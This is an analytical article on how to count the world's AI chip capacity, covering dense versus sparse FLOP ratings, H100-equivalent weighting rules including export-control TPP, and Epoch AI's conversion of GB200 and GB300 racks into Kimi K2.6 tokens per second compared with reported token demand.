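Nvidia's data-centre chips since the A100 can skip half of the multiplications in a matrix if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Nvidia therefore publishes two ratings for many formats. The dense rating assumes that the chip does every multiplication, and the sparse rating, usually twice as high, assumes that it skips half. Most models don't have zeros in the required pattern, so the dense rating is the better guide to what a chip can do.

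Mixing sparse and dense ratings gives the wrong H100e count. Nvidia's sparse FP8 rating for a GB200 rack is 720,000 trillion operations per second, or 10,000 trillion for each of its 72 GPUs. Dividing the per-GPU figure by the H100's dense 1,979 trillion makes each GPU count as 5.05 H100e instead of 2.53. For the 2.54 million Blackwells that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold through October 2025, this mistake would overstate the total by 6.4 million H100e.

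Dense and sparse ratings are easy to confuse because their labels are often missing or wrong. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists the B200 at 4,500 trillion FP8 operations per second and the newer B300 at 10,000 trillion. The first figure is a dense rating and the second appears to be a sparse one, so the B300 looks more than twice as fast at FP8, where it has no real advantage.

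Nvidia's own page for its DGX GB300 system almost certainly mislabels the rack's FP8 speed. It lists 720,000 trillion operations per second "without sparsity", which would make the dense speed 10,000 trillion per chip. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* describes the FP8 speed as unchanged from the GB200. A GB200 rack's dense 4-bit rating is already 720,000 trillion, so if its dense FP8 rating were the same, the chips would gain no speed from the shorter format.

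Halving a chip's sparse rating does not reliably give its dense rating. The GB300's sparse rating in 4-bit arithmetic is 20,000 trillion operations per second, only a third higher than its dense rating of 15,000 trillion.

### Where the format changes the answer

For most chips, the ratio of their speed to the H100's is the same whether the analyst uses 16-bit or 8-bit ratings, because going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the rated speed of both chips.

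Google's TPU v4 is an exception because it runs at 275 trillion operations per second in both formats, while the H100 goes from 989.5 trillion in 16-bit to 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. The TPU v4 therefore counts as 0.28 H100e in 16-bit terms and 0.14 in 8-bit terms. The choice of format hardly affects estimates of today's fleet, since Google bought only about 260,000 TPU v4s in the period that Epoch AI covers. In Epoch AI's data for the last two months of 2022, however, using the 16-bit weight would raise the capacity that Google added by two thirds.

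The 4-bit ratings make a far bigger difference, because Blackwell chips have a 4-bit floating-point format that the H100 lacks. They also differ between two chips that have the same 8-bit rating. The figures below are dense ratings per chip, derived from Nvidia's rack totals for the GB200 and GB300.

| Format | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 relative to GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating-point | 2,500 trillion | 2,500 trillion | 1 |
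| 8-bit floating-point | 5,000 trillion | 5,000 trillion | 1 |
| 4-bit floating-point | 10,000 trillion | 15,000 trillion | 1.5 |

An "8-bit" rating can be ambiguous, because a chip may run 8-bit integer (INT8) and 8-bit floating-point arithmetic at very different speeds. Nvidia removed most of the INT8 capacity from the GB300. A GB300 rack is rated at 24,000 trillion INT8 operations per second, or 333 trillion per chip, compared with 720,000 trillion for a GB200 rack. Ranking chips by INT8 alone would put the GB300 below the A100, a chip from 2020. Epoch AI avoids this by using each chip's faster 8-bit format.

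### Three weighting rules

Analysts have dealt with the variety of formats in different ways, and each way implies a view of what a low-precision operation is worth.

The simplest method is to compare every chip in the same number format. Epoch AI uses 8 bits, and Pilz and colleagues use 16. This method ignores extra speed in any other format, so a GB300 counts the same as a GB200 even though it is 50% faster in 4-bit work and Nvidia charges more for it. For chips that lack an 8-bit format, Epoch AI uses their rated speed in a longer one, in effect counting a 16-bit operation as an 8-bit one.

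Performance figures are easy to compare only if they use the same number format. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would reach 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit rating gives about 20 million H100e, but dividing by its 8-bit rating, which most H100e figures use, would wrongly give 10 million. The difference matters when comparing that machine with all the world's chips, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at more than 15 million H100e.

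Another option is to use each chip's speed in its fastest format. Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025), in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends*, do nearly this in a chart of processors ranging from sub-watt devices to data-centre systems. They usually plot a chip's speed in the format that runs models best, considering both accuracy and speed. For most chips, that is INT8 or a 16-bit format. They also mark the format of each point, so readers can see which comparisons are between different formats.

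When chips are summed across the fleet, the fastest-format rule counts a 4-bit operation the same as an 8-bit or 16-bit one, so a GB300 counts as 7.58 H100e. That figure is right only for an owner who would run everything in 8 bits on an H100 and everything in 4 bits on a GB300, with no loss of quality.

US export rules multiply speed by bit length. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the definition of this score, called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

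**TPP = trillions of dense operations per second × bit length of each operation**

If a chip supports several formats, its highest TPP counts. When an operation multiplies two numbers of different bit lengths, the longer length is used. The strictest controls begin at a TPP of 4,800, which a chip can reach with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. The A100's TPP of 4,992 is just above that threshold, while the H20's 2,368 is just below the 2,400 at which one of the lower tiers begins.

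TPP counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, and a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one. A chip that doubles its speed each time the number of bits halves therefore gets the same score in every format. This removes the artificial advantage of short formats and lets analysts compare chips that have no format in common. It also brings the TPU v4 back up to 0.28 H100e, although an owner running 8-bit models would get only half that much from it.

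The GB300 shows a weakness in the rule. Its TPP is 40,000 in 8-bit arithmetic but 60,000 in 4-bit, because it does three times as many operations per second when the number of bits halves. The rule uses the higher score, so it counts the GB300 as 3.79 H100e, 50% more than a GB200, even if the owner never uses 4-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Fixed 16-bit | Fixed 8-bit | Fastest format | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
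| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| TPU v4 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GB200 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| GB300 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 7.58 | 3.79 |

The fastest-format column leaves out a 4-bit integer mode that the A100 has and the H100 lacks. Counting it would double the A100's weight, another odd result of weighting chips by their fastest format.

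The choice of measure can change which chip appears to be better value. Epoch AI used TPP instead of H100e when it compared the performance per dollar of AI chips. By TPP, GB300s offered 32% more performance per dollar than GB200s in late 2025. They offered about 12% less when measured by 8-bit performance, because the GB300 costs more and is no faster at 8-bit.

### What a 4-bit weighting does to the fleet

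Epoch AI's sales table adds up to about 17.3 million H100e after correcting the number of Trainium2s to 1.4 million. The table stops around the end of October 2025 for Nvidia and Google, so the total is lower than the 20 million H100e sold by the end of the year. Reweighting the same chips gives the following totals.

| Rule | Fleet total | Blackwell's share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 8-bit | 17.3 million | 37% |
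| Fixed 16-bit | 17.4 million | 37% |
| TPP | 18.6 million | 41% |
| 4-bit floating-point where available, otherwise 8-bit | 26.2 million | 58% |

Moving from 8-bit to 16-bit ratings changes the total by less than 1%. Using 4-bit ratings raises it by about half, and nearly all the increase comes from Blackwell chips. At 4-bit ratings, the 937,000 B300s would count as 7.1 million H100e, more than all the H100s, H200s and H800s together. AMD's MI350X and MI355X also support 4-bit arithmetic, but AMD had sold only about 53,000 of them.

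The 26.2 million is a ceiling, because it assumes that Blackwell chips do all their work in 4 bits. If a chip does some of its operations in 8 bits and the rest in 4, its average speed is:

**average speed = 1 ÷ (8-bit share ÷ 8-bit speed + 4-bit share ÷ 4-bit speed)**

If half of all operations were in 4 bits, a GB300 would average 7,500 trillion operations per second, or 3.79 H100e, and a GB200 about 6,670 trillion, or 3.37 H100e. The GB300's advantage would shrink from 50% to about 12%, because the slower 8-bit half would take up most of both chips' time. The fleet total would be about 19.9 million H100e, only 15% above the 8-bit figure. 4-bit arithmetic therefore adds much to the world's capacity only when most operations use it.

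In this half-and-half case, TPP happens to give exactly the right weight for the GB300, but it gives the GB200 a weight of 2.53 H100e, which is 25% too low.

### Which formats developers use

Whether to give those 4-bit ratings any weight depends on which formats developers use. New formats have spread slowly in training. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, were each used to train half of models after about three years and became the default within five. In May 2025, BF16 was late in its cycle and FP8 training was just emerging. If FP8 followed the same pattern, it would become standard around 2028.

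Epoch AI gives a different impression when it explains why its H100e uses 8 bits. It says 8-bit formats are already widely used for running models, and for training them at major AI labs. Both accounts can be right if the biggest labs switched first. But the claim about the labs is Epoch AI's understanding, and leading US developers publish little about how they train their models.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model in FP8, and its training error stayed close to that of a 16-bit version. DeepSeek's later V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It stores the parameters in the model's experts (blocks of the network, of which only a few are active for each token) in 4 bits each and the rest in 8.

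One reason to do this is to save memory. V4-Pro's parameters would take up 1,600 gigabytes in 8 bits, while a server with eight B200s has about 1,440 gigabytes of memory, based on the 180 gigabytes per chip listed in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The model fits on that server only if much of it is stored in a shorter format.

A model can store its parameters in 4 bits without calculating in 4 bits. A Blackwell chip reaches its 4-bit rating only when both numbers in a multiplication are 4-bit. If it multiplies a 4-bit parameter by an 8-bit number, it runs at its 8-bit speed, and the export rules would also count that as an 8-bit operation. An analyst who knows that a model has 4-bit parameters therefore still knows little about how much 4-bit arithmetic the fleet is doing.

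There is even less evidence on accuracy. Accuracy is hard to preserve at 4 bits because 4 bits can represent at most 16 different values, compared with 256 for 8 bits and 65,536 for 16. Blackwell chips reduce the rounding error by giving each small group of numbers its own scale. DeepSeek went further and simulated 4-bit rounding during training so that the model could learn to tolerate it, probably because rounding a finished model would have made it less accurate.

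The accuracy lost by using 4-bit numbers depends on the task, on which parts of the model use them, and on whether the developer trained the model for them, so there is no general figure. Training entirely in 4 bits is harder than running a finished model that way, and Epoch AI wrote in May 2025 that keeping such training stable remained a challenge. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found no evidence at the time of its analysis that developers had used Blackwell's low-precision features for training at scale, though it thought some might in 2026.

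On this evidence, 8 bits is the most sensible format for a headline estimate of the fleet. It probably overstates what older chips can do in inference and what newer ones can do in 16-bit training, but by less than the other formats would distort the total. A 4-bit figure is worth publishing beside it, as long as readers know it is an upper limit.

### Rated speed and achieved speed

The usual measure of how close a chip comes to its rated speed is utilisation:

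**utilisation = operations the model needs per token × tokens processed per second ÷ rated operations per second**

Utilisation can be low because a chip is waiting for data, because its software was written for a different chip and suits it badly, or because the matrices are too small to keep the whole chip occupied. Epoch AI's fit to the Kimi K2.5 benchmark runs puts utilisation at 65% of rated arithmetic speed when arithmetic is the bottleneck, and it is lower when memory is.

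Utilisation figures should also be reported with the number format they refer to. If a chip's 8-bit rating is twice its 16-bit rating, a training run that achieves 40% of the 16-bit rating achieves 20% of the 8-bit rating.

Because H100e is a ratio, low utilisation distorts it only when utilisation differs between chips. If every chip achieved 40% of its rating, a GB200 would still do 2.53 times the work of an H100. If H100s achieved 40% and GB200s 35%, perhaps because developers had had less time to tune software for them, a GB200 would be worth 2.21 H100e. If GB200s achieved 50% and H100s stayed at 40%, it would be worth 3.16. Either change would alter the fleet total by more than a switch between 8-bit and 16-bit ratings.

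The ratings are manufacturers' claims, and the 2025 export rule uses the highest speed that the manufacturer advertises. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters apply for case-by-case approval to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below a separate limit. But an independent US laboratory must first confirm the specifications, though it can test a sample from each batch instead of every chip.

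Small errors in a rating can matter near such thresholds. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts the TPP of AMD's MI325X at 20,800, based on a rounded 16-bit rating. The 8-bit rating that SemiAnalysis lists gives 20,920, less than half a percent below the limit.

### The case for counting FLOP/s

Rated speed is still the standard weight despite these problems. Its main advantage is that the ratings are public for nearly all major chips, so two analysts who agree on the number of chips and the format will get the same total, and anyone can check it.

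Weighting chips by their performance on real workloads requires test results, which are much scarcer. SemiAnalysis's public inference benchmarks cover nine chips, all from Nvidia or AMD. Chips from Google, Amazon and Huawei make up more than a quarter of the 17.3 million H100e in the reweighted fleet, and an analyst would have to guess their performance.

Rated speed also doesn't depend on any particular AI model, so an A100's rating of 624 trillion operations per second is the same in 2026 as it was in 2022. A weight based on tokens per second changes with the size of the model, the length of the prompt and the software, so a series that starts in 2022 would have to either keep using a model that nobody runs any more or switch models partway through.

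Rated speed also relates directly to the size of training runs, which researchers measure in total operations. For example, 100,000 H100e running for 90 days at 40% of their 16-bit rating would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A forecaster can change the assumed utilisation or run length without recounting any chips.

Weighting chips by FLOP/s is simple, but it leaves out memory and the links between chips, which is why Epoch AI's growth rates for agentic inference and 8-bit arithmetic differ. An H200 counts as exactly one H100, although its extra memory lets it serve larger models.

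## Converting the fleet into tokens per second

To weight chips by tokens per second, an analyst has to pick an AI model and a kind of request. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, published in May 2026, works through the calculation for the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, which accounted for about 40% of the fleet's rated arithmetic speed at the end of 2025. It uses Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi's design is public, while outsiders know little about the designs of the leading closed models.

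Epoch AI assumes all the chips are in 72-chip NVL72 racks, so the fleet's output is the number of racks times the output per rack.

| | GB200 rack | GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 720,000 trillion | 1,080,000 trillion |
| 8-bit operations per second | 360,000 trillion | 360,000 trillion |
| Memory | 13.4 terabytes | 20.7 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 terabytes per second | 576 terabytes per second |
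| Racks sold by the end of 2025 | 27,000 | 21,000 |
| Chips | 1.9 million | 1.5 million |

The standard request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Epoch AI based these lengths on a16z's *State of AI*, a study of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. The average request in the study had about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens, and Epoch AI rounded both numbers up to match a common benchmark.

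### Prefill: reading the prompt

A language model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. For each stage, Epoch AI calculates how long the chips need for arithmetic and how long they need to move data between their memory and their arithmetic units. Chips can mostly do both at once, so the slower job sets the pace:

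**time for a stage = the longer of (arithmetic time, data-movement time)**

Most of the arithmetic in prefill comes from the model's parameters. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for any one token. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) gives the same numbers for the original model. Each parameter in use requires one multiplication and one addition, so the model performs 64 billion operations per token, or 512 trillion for the prompt. A GB200 rack can do that in 0.71 milliseconds in 4-bit arithmetic.

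The rest comes from attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the tokens before it:

**attention operations per token = 2 × numbers per comparison × earlier tokens × heads × layers**

SemiAnalysis lists Kimi K2.6 as having 61 layers (the model's successive blocks), with 64 heads (comparisons that run side by side) in each layer and 256 numbers per comparison. Each pair of tokens therefore takes about 2 million operations. A token in an 8,000-token prompt has 4,000 tokens before it on average, so attention takes about 64 trillion operations for the whole prompt. Epoch AI assumes that the chips do these operations in 8-bit arithmetic, so attention adds 0.18 milliseconds. This brings the total to about 0.9 milliseconds, which Epoch AI rounds to 1.

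The chips also have to read the parameters from memory. At half a byte each, 1 trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which a rack needs 0.87 milliseconds to read. But one read serves the whole batch, the group of requests that the rack processes together. The rack then saves its intermediate results for each token in the KV cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them during decode. Saving these results, about 280 megabytes per prompt, takes only 0.0005 milliseconds.

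Prefill for a batch of 100 prompts takes about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and less than 1 millisecond of data movement, so faster memory would hardly speed it up.

### Decode: writing the answer

Decode is slower because each new token depends on the one before it. The rack can't write all 1,000 tokens of an answer in parallel, so it has to read the parameters 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds. It also has to read each user's KV cache for every new token, which adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user over the whole answer.

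Decode requires less arithmetic than prefill, because the rack processes only 1,000 tokens per user instead of 8,000. The parameters account for about 0.09 milliseconds per user and attention for about 0.19 milliseconds, which is more than attention takes for the entire prompt. Attention takes longer in decode because Kimi K2.6 compresses the KV cache to save memory, and working directly on the compressed data requires about four times as many attention operations.

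For a batch of B requests, the times in milliseconds are:

| Stage | Arithmetic | Data movement | Slower job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B | Arithmetic |
| Decode | 0.3 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B | Data movement |

Epoch AI's post derives 0.3 milliseconds for the arithmetic in decode but uses 0.5 when it combines the two stages. Recalculating from the model's dimensions gives 0.28, so 0.3 appears to be right. Using 0.5 instead of 0.3 lowers a rack's theoretical maximum from about 770,000 output tokens per second to 667,000. The calculations below use 0.5 to stay comparable with Epoch AI's results.

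### Overlapping the stages and filling the batch

During decode, the arithmetic units are mostly waiting for data. A technique called chunked prefill puts them to work by splitting the next batch's prompts into pieces and processing them alongside the current batch's answers. The time for a full cycle is then the longer of the total arithmetic time and the total data-movement time:

**cycle time in milliseconds = the longer of (1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)**

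With 869 requests in the batch, the two are equal, at about 1,300 milliseconds. Running the stages one after the other would take about 2,170 milliseconds, so overlapping them raises output by two thirds. The gain is smaller when one job takes most of the time. With only 100 requests, overlapping cuts the total time by about 10%.

The batch size matters even more, because the rack spends the same 868 milliseconds reading parameters whether it serves one user or a thousand.

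| Requests in batch | Cycle time | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 919 ms | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 400 | 1,069 ms | 374,000 | 935 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 667,000 | 333 |

Beyond 869 requests, the arithmetic units are always busy, and a larger batch only makes each user wait longer. The speeds per user in the table are far above what real services offer. Epoch AI requires 35 tokens per second, about the speed of Moonshot's own service. In tests, the trade-off between total output and speed per user is much steeper than in this theory. SemiAnalysis found that a GB200 chip processed 8,980 tokens per second when each user received 64 per second, but only 733 when each user received 141.

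Speculative decoding also reduces the time spent reading parameters. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. Each correct prediction saves one full read of the parameters. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed for a given batch size. Prefill gets no faster, so total output rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.

If the stages already overlap and the batch is large enough, speculative decoding doesn't raise the rack's maximum throughput, because arithmetic is the limit. But it lets the rack reach that maximum with fewer users. In the simple formula, dividing the data-movement time by three lowers the necessary batch from 869 requests to about 217.

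Epoch AI's fuller calculation accounts for attention steps that cannot overlap as completely. Epoch AI gives the theoretical output of a GB200 rack as 610,000 tokens per second in one place and 640,000 in another, and does not explain the difference. This difference is only 5%, and rounding removes it once Epoch AI corrects the theoretical figure against real tests.

### Calibrating against real tests

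Epoch AI corrected the theory using the 111 runs of Kimi K2.5 in SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark. K2.5 has the same design as K2.6. Each run records how long users waited for the first token and how quickly the rest followed. Besides the 65% arithmetic efficiency and 30% memory efficiency, the best fit includes a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token for communication, scheduling and other overheads. The memory figure also reflects the time chips spend sending data to each other, which the model does not calculate.

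The runs can separate the three effects because each matters most under different conditions. The fixed delay matters most in small batches. Over 1,000 tokens it totals 5 seconds, nearly six times the theoretical time for reading the parameters, so a rack needs many users to spread the delay over more tokens. With a large enough batch, arithmetic is again the limit and only the 65% matters. Multiplying either theoretical figure by 65% gives Epoch AI's result of about 400,000 output tokens per second per rack.

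This result extrapolates well beyond the tests. Before the correction, the theory overestimated the measured speeds fivefold on average, though by less in the fastest runs. The largest Kimi tests also used far fewer chips than a full rack.

Newer tests suggest that 400,000 is too high for the software available in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T* (2026) lists 13,143 tokens per second for each GB200 chip, with the same request lengths and 50 tokens per second for each user. That figure must include input tokens, because the same page lists 3,146 per chip for an AMD system that serves about 29 users at 50 tokens per second, or only 1,450 output tokens per second in total. With eight input tokens for every output token, each GB200 chip produces about 1,460 output tokens per second, and a rack produces about 105,000.

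That is roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. Part of the gap comes from the speed each user received, since a rack serving each user at 35 tokens per second could serve more users. Results also vary a lot with software and settings: SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* (2026) gives only 4,594 tokens per second for a GB200 chip at the same speed per user. Epoch AI's 400,000 is best read as what a well-tuned full rack might achieve.

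### From one rack to the fleet

At 400,000 tokens per second each, the 27,000 GB200 racks would produce 10.8 billion output tokens per second. The 21,000 GB300 racks would add 8.4 billion at the same speed, or 12.6 billion if they gained the full 50% from their higher 4-bit speed. The total would be between 19 billion and 23 billion. Epoch AI reports 20 billion. At the rates from the two benchmark results, the same chips would produce about 5 billion or 2 billion.

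Epoch AI's estimate depends on the 4-bit ratings. But Kimi K2.6 stores only some of its parameters in 4 bits, and storing them that way doesn't guarantee 4-bit arithmetic. If all the arithmetic with parameters ran in 8 bits, the time per request on a GB200 rack would rise from about 1.17 milliseconds to 1.97 milliseconds, cutting output by 41%. The calibration may already include part of this loss, because the slowdown would show up as lower arithmetic efficiency.

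The estimate also counts racks sold rather than racks running. In Epoch AI's sales model, 2.54 million Blackwell chips had been sold through October 2025. If chips start running three months after they are sold, fewer than three quarters of the 3.4 million chips would have been running at the end of the year. Some of those would have been training models instead of serving users. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out about 60% of the world's arithmetic capacity, including every Hopper chip and TPU.

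### Why long prompts cut output fortyfold

Epoch AI repeated the calculation for 25,000-token prompts, which are typical of AI agents writing code, and for 128,000-token prompts, which represent long agent sessions. Each answer still has 1,000 tokens. The fleet's output falls from 20 billion tokens per second to 6 billion and then to 500 million.

The cause is mainly attention. A prompt with 16 times as many tokens also gives each token 16 times as many predecessors on average, so attention in prefill takes 256 times as many operations. The times below, recalculated from the model's dimensions, are for one request on a GB200 rack running at its full rated speed.

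| Prompt length | Arithmetic with parameters | Attention | Total | Fleet output per second | Fleet input and output per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 1.2 ms | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 2.3 ms | 2.3 ms | 4.6 ms | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 11.5 ms | 48.3 ms | 59.8 ms | 500 million | 65 billion |

At 128,000 tokens, attention takes 81% of Kimi K2's time. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025), the model's designers gave it half as many attention heads as DeepSeek's V3 because doubling the number would have increased the arithmetic at that length by 83% for a small gain in quality.

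The last column shows that much of the fortyfold drop comes from counting only output tokens. A rack that answers a 128,000-token prompt processes all of that input to produce 1,000 tokens of output. If input tokens count too, the fleet's capacity falls less than threefold between the shortest and longest prompts.

The figure of 500 million is also too low for most agents, because Epoch AI treats every request as new. An agent usually resends the conversation at each step with a little added, and the rack can reuse the KV cache for the part it has already processed. If 90% of a 128,000-token prompt were in the cache, the time spent on arithmetic would fall from about 60 milliseconds to 13. Output could then rise nearly fivefold, provided memory didn't limit it. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a newer test, AgentX, that replays the structure of recorded coding sessions, including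 this kind of reuse.

### Comparing capacity with reported traffic

Companies usually report input and output tokens together, so their figures need converting before they can be compared with the fleet's output. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) puts the company's traffic at more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, or about 1.2 billion tokens per second. If there were eight input tokens for every output token, about 135 million of those were output tokens.

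Epoch AI uses an estimate from the research firm Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter for all providers together, or about 5 billion per second. A summary of the firm's later report, *The State of the AI Economy* (2026), puts the total at more than 30 quadrillion a month, or 11.4 billion per second.

| | Input and output per second | Output per second, 8,000-token prompts | Output per second, 25,000-token prompts | Output per second, 128,000-token prompts |
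|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2026 | 1.2 billion | 135 million | 47 million | 9 million |
| All providers, earlier estimate | 5 billion | 560 million | 195 million | 39 million |
| All providers, later estimate | 11.4 billion | 1.3 billion | 440 million | 88 million |
| Epoch AI's capacity, end of 2025 | | 20 billion | 6 billion | 500 million |

Epoch AI concludes that the GB200s and GB300s could serve all the world's traffic if prompts were short or medium, but does not claim this for the longest prompts. It appears to have compared the 5 billion, which includes input, with the fleet's capacity for output alone. After conversion, the chips could handle even the later, larger total at all three lengths, using 6% to 18% of their capacity.

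That comfortable margin depends on the figure of 400,000 tokens per second per rack. At the speeds SemiAnalysis measured, the later total would use 25% to 66% of the chips' capacity with 8,000-token prompts. That share would be higher if the world used larger models than Kimi K2.6, and lower if it used smaller ones.

The global total is uncertain. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) reports on a study of 380 trillion OpenRouter tokens from January 2024 to April 2026, and says they represent about 2% of monthly global use. But 2% of Exponential View's earlier total would be about 270 trillion tokens in one month, or 70% of what the study covered in 28 months. Either OpenRouter's share is well below 2% or the two sources define global use differently, for example in whether they count the summaries Google adds to search results.

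*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) starts from energy instead of chips. It compares global token supply with demand, treating each token as a physical quantity that takes energy to produce.

### Does demand outgrow supply?

Epoch AI projects that the fleet's capacity to serve a fixed model will grow 3.4-fold a year, in line with its total arithmetic speed; total memory bandwidth is growing somewhat faster. At that rate, the range of 500 million to 20 billion would have grown to 1.4 billion to 55 billion by the end of October 2026. Demand appeared to be growing about tenfold a year, so Epoch AI warned of a coming shortage. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that posts in this series give the views of their authors, here Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, and not those of Epoch AI.

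Google's monthly traffic rose about sevenfold, not tenfold, in the year to May 2026, from roughly 480 trillion tokens. Much of that growth came in an early jump to 980 trillion by June 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*. Traffic then grew only about 3.3-fold over the next eleven months, close to Epoch AI's growth rate for supply.

A narrower series covers the tokens that customers use through Google's API, which lets outside software call its models. These tokens made up about a quarter of Google's total in May 2026.

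| Quarter | Tokens per minute through Google's API |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 7 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | more than 10 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | 16 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 22 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | nearly 32 billion |

The first two figures come from Google's *Q4 earnings call*, the next two from Pichai (2026), *Q2 2026 earnings call*, and the latest from Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Together they show about 4.6-fold growth in a year, which is faster than the projected 3.4-fold growth in supply but happens to match Epoch AI's November estimate of growth in the world's capacity for agentic inference.

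However, traffic doesn't measure unmet demand. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2026 that the company was still "supply constrained", so its customers might have used more tokens if it had had more chips. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic cut users' quotas at peak hours. These are better signs of a shortage than the gap between the two growth rates, although they don't show how large the shortage is.

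Falling prices affect the comparison in the other direction. The shortage forecast is for demand at a fixed price, but token prices have dropped while traffic has grown. According to the summary of Exponential View's report, each 10% price cut raises use by 12% to 18%. If that pattern held for larger cuts, a price drop by a factor of about four to nine would increase use tenfold, even with no other growth in demand. Prices have fallen by amounts in that range before. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o was four to six times cheaper at launch than GPT-4 had been.

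The size of the models behind the traffic is the biggest unknown, as Emberson and Sevilla acknowledge. If users move from a large model to a small one that does the same job, token counts can rise while the load on the chips falls. Google calls its smaller Gemini Flash models its workhorses, and Pichai said the cost of an answer in its AI search mode was the lowest since launch.

The leading models are probably more expensive to serve than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5's output as Moonshot charged for Kimi K2.6's. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot charges close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 almost four times as expensive to serve. At that ratio, the fleet would produce about 5 billion tokens per second instead of 20 billion. Better efficiency raises demand for a model of a given size by making it more useful, but also lowers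 demand by letting smaller models replace it.

To estimate demand without relying on traffic totals, Epoch AI looked at software engineers, who are among the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens per person per day, assuming 25 input tokens per output token. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Around 47% of the world's 30 million software engineers use AI daily. If they all used it at rates between these two, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

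Even the top of that range is within Epoch AI's capacity estimate of 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts, but it is eight times the capacity with 128,000-token prompts. However, it assumes that about 14 million engineers each spend Apple's maximum every working day. That would cost more than $1 trillion a year, while Exponential View expected the entire generative AI industry to earn about $175 billion in 2026.

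## Why measured token output per chip varies

A token-weighted estimate of the fleet requires a single output figure, in tokens per second, for each type of chip. But measured output varies between tests of the same chip because it depends on the model, the length of the requests, the speed each user gets, the links to other chips, and the software. Any of these can change output severalfold.

These conditions affect some chips more than others, so they also change the ratio between two chips' outputs. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight types of accelerator and found that the best one depended on model size, text length and the number of requests processed together.

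### The speed promised to each user

Much of the public evidence comes from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's open-source benchmark. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes the first version, which ran every night on hundreds of chips. It used three kinds of request: 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out to represent chat, 1,024 in and 8,192 out for reasoning, and 8,192 in and 1,024 out for summaries. The prompts were random sequences so that chips could not save work by reusing part of an earlier prompt.

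For each chip and model, the benchmark raises the number of simultaneous requests in steps and tries different ways of splitting the model among chips. It then plots output per chip against speed per user and keeps the settings that no other setting beats on both. The result is a curve rather than a single score. As long as every request is actively producing text, each point on the curve follows a simple rule:

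**output tokens per second per chip = simultaneous requests per chip × output tokens per second per user**

Serving more users at once raises total output but slows the output each user receives. MLCommons, the industry group behind the MLPerf benchmarks, published a wide range of results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 in November 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a system handling five requests at once produced 804 output tokens per second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, total output was 61 times as high, at 48,929 tokens per second, but each user received only 32 per second, a fifth of the earlier speed. The slowest tenth of requests in the larger test also waited more than nine seconds for their first token, compared with about 0.2 seconds in the smaller test.

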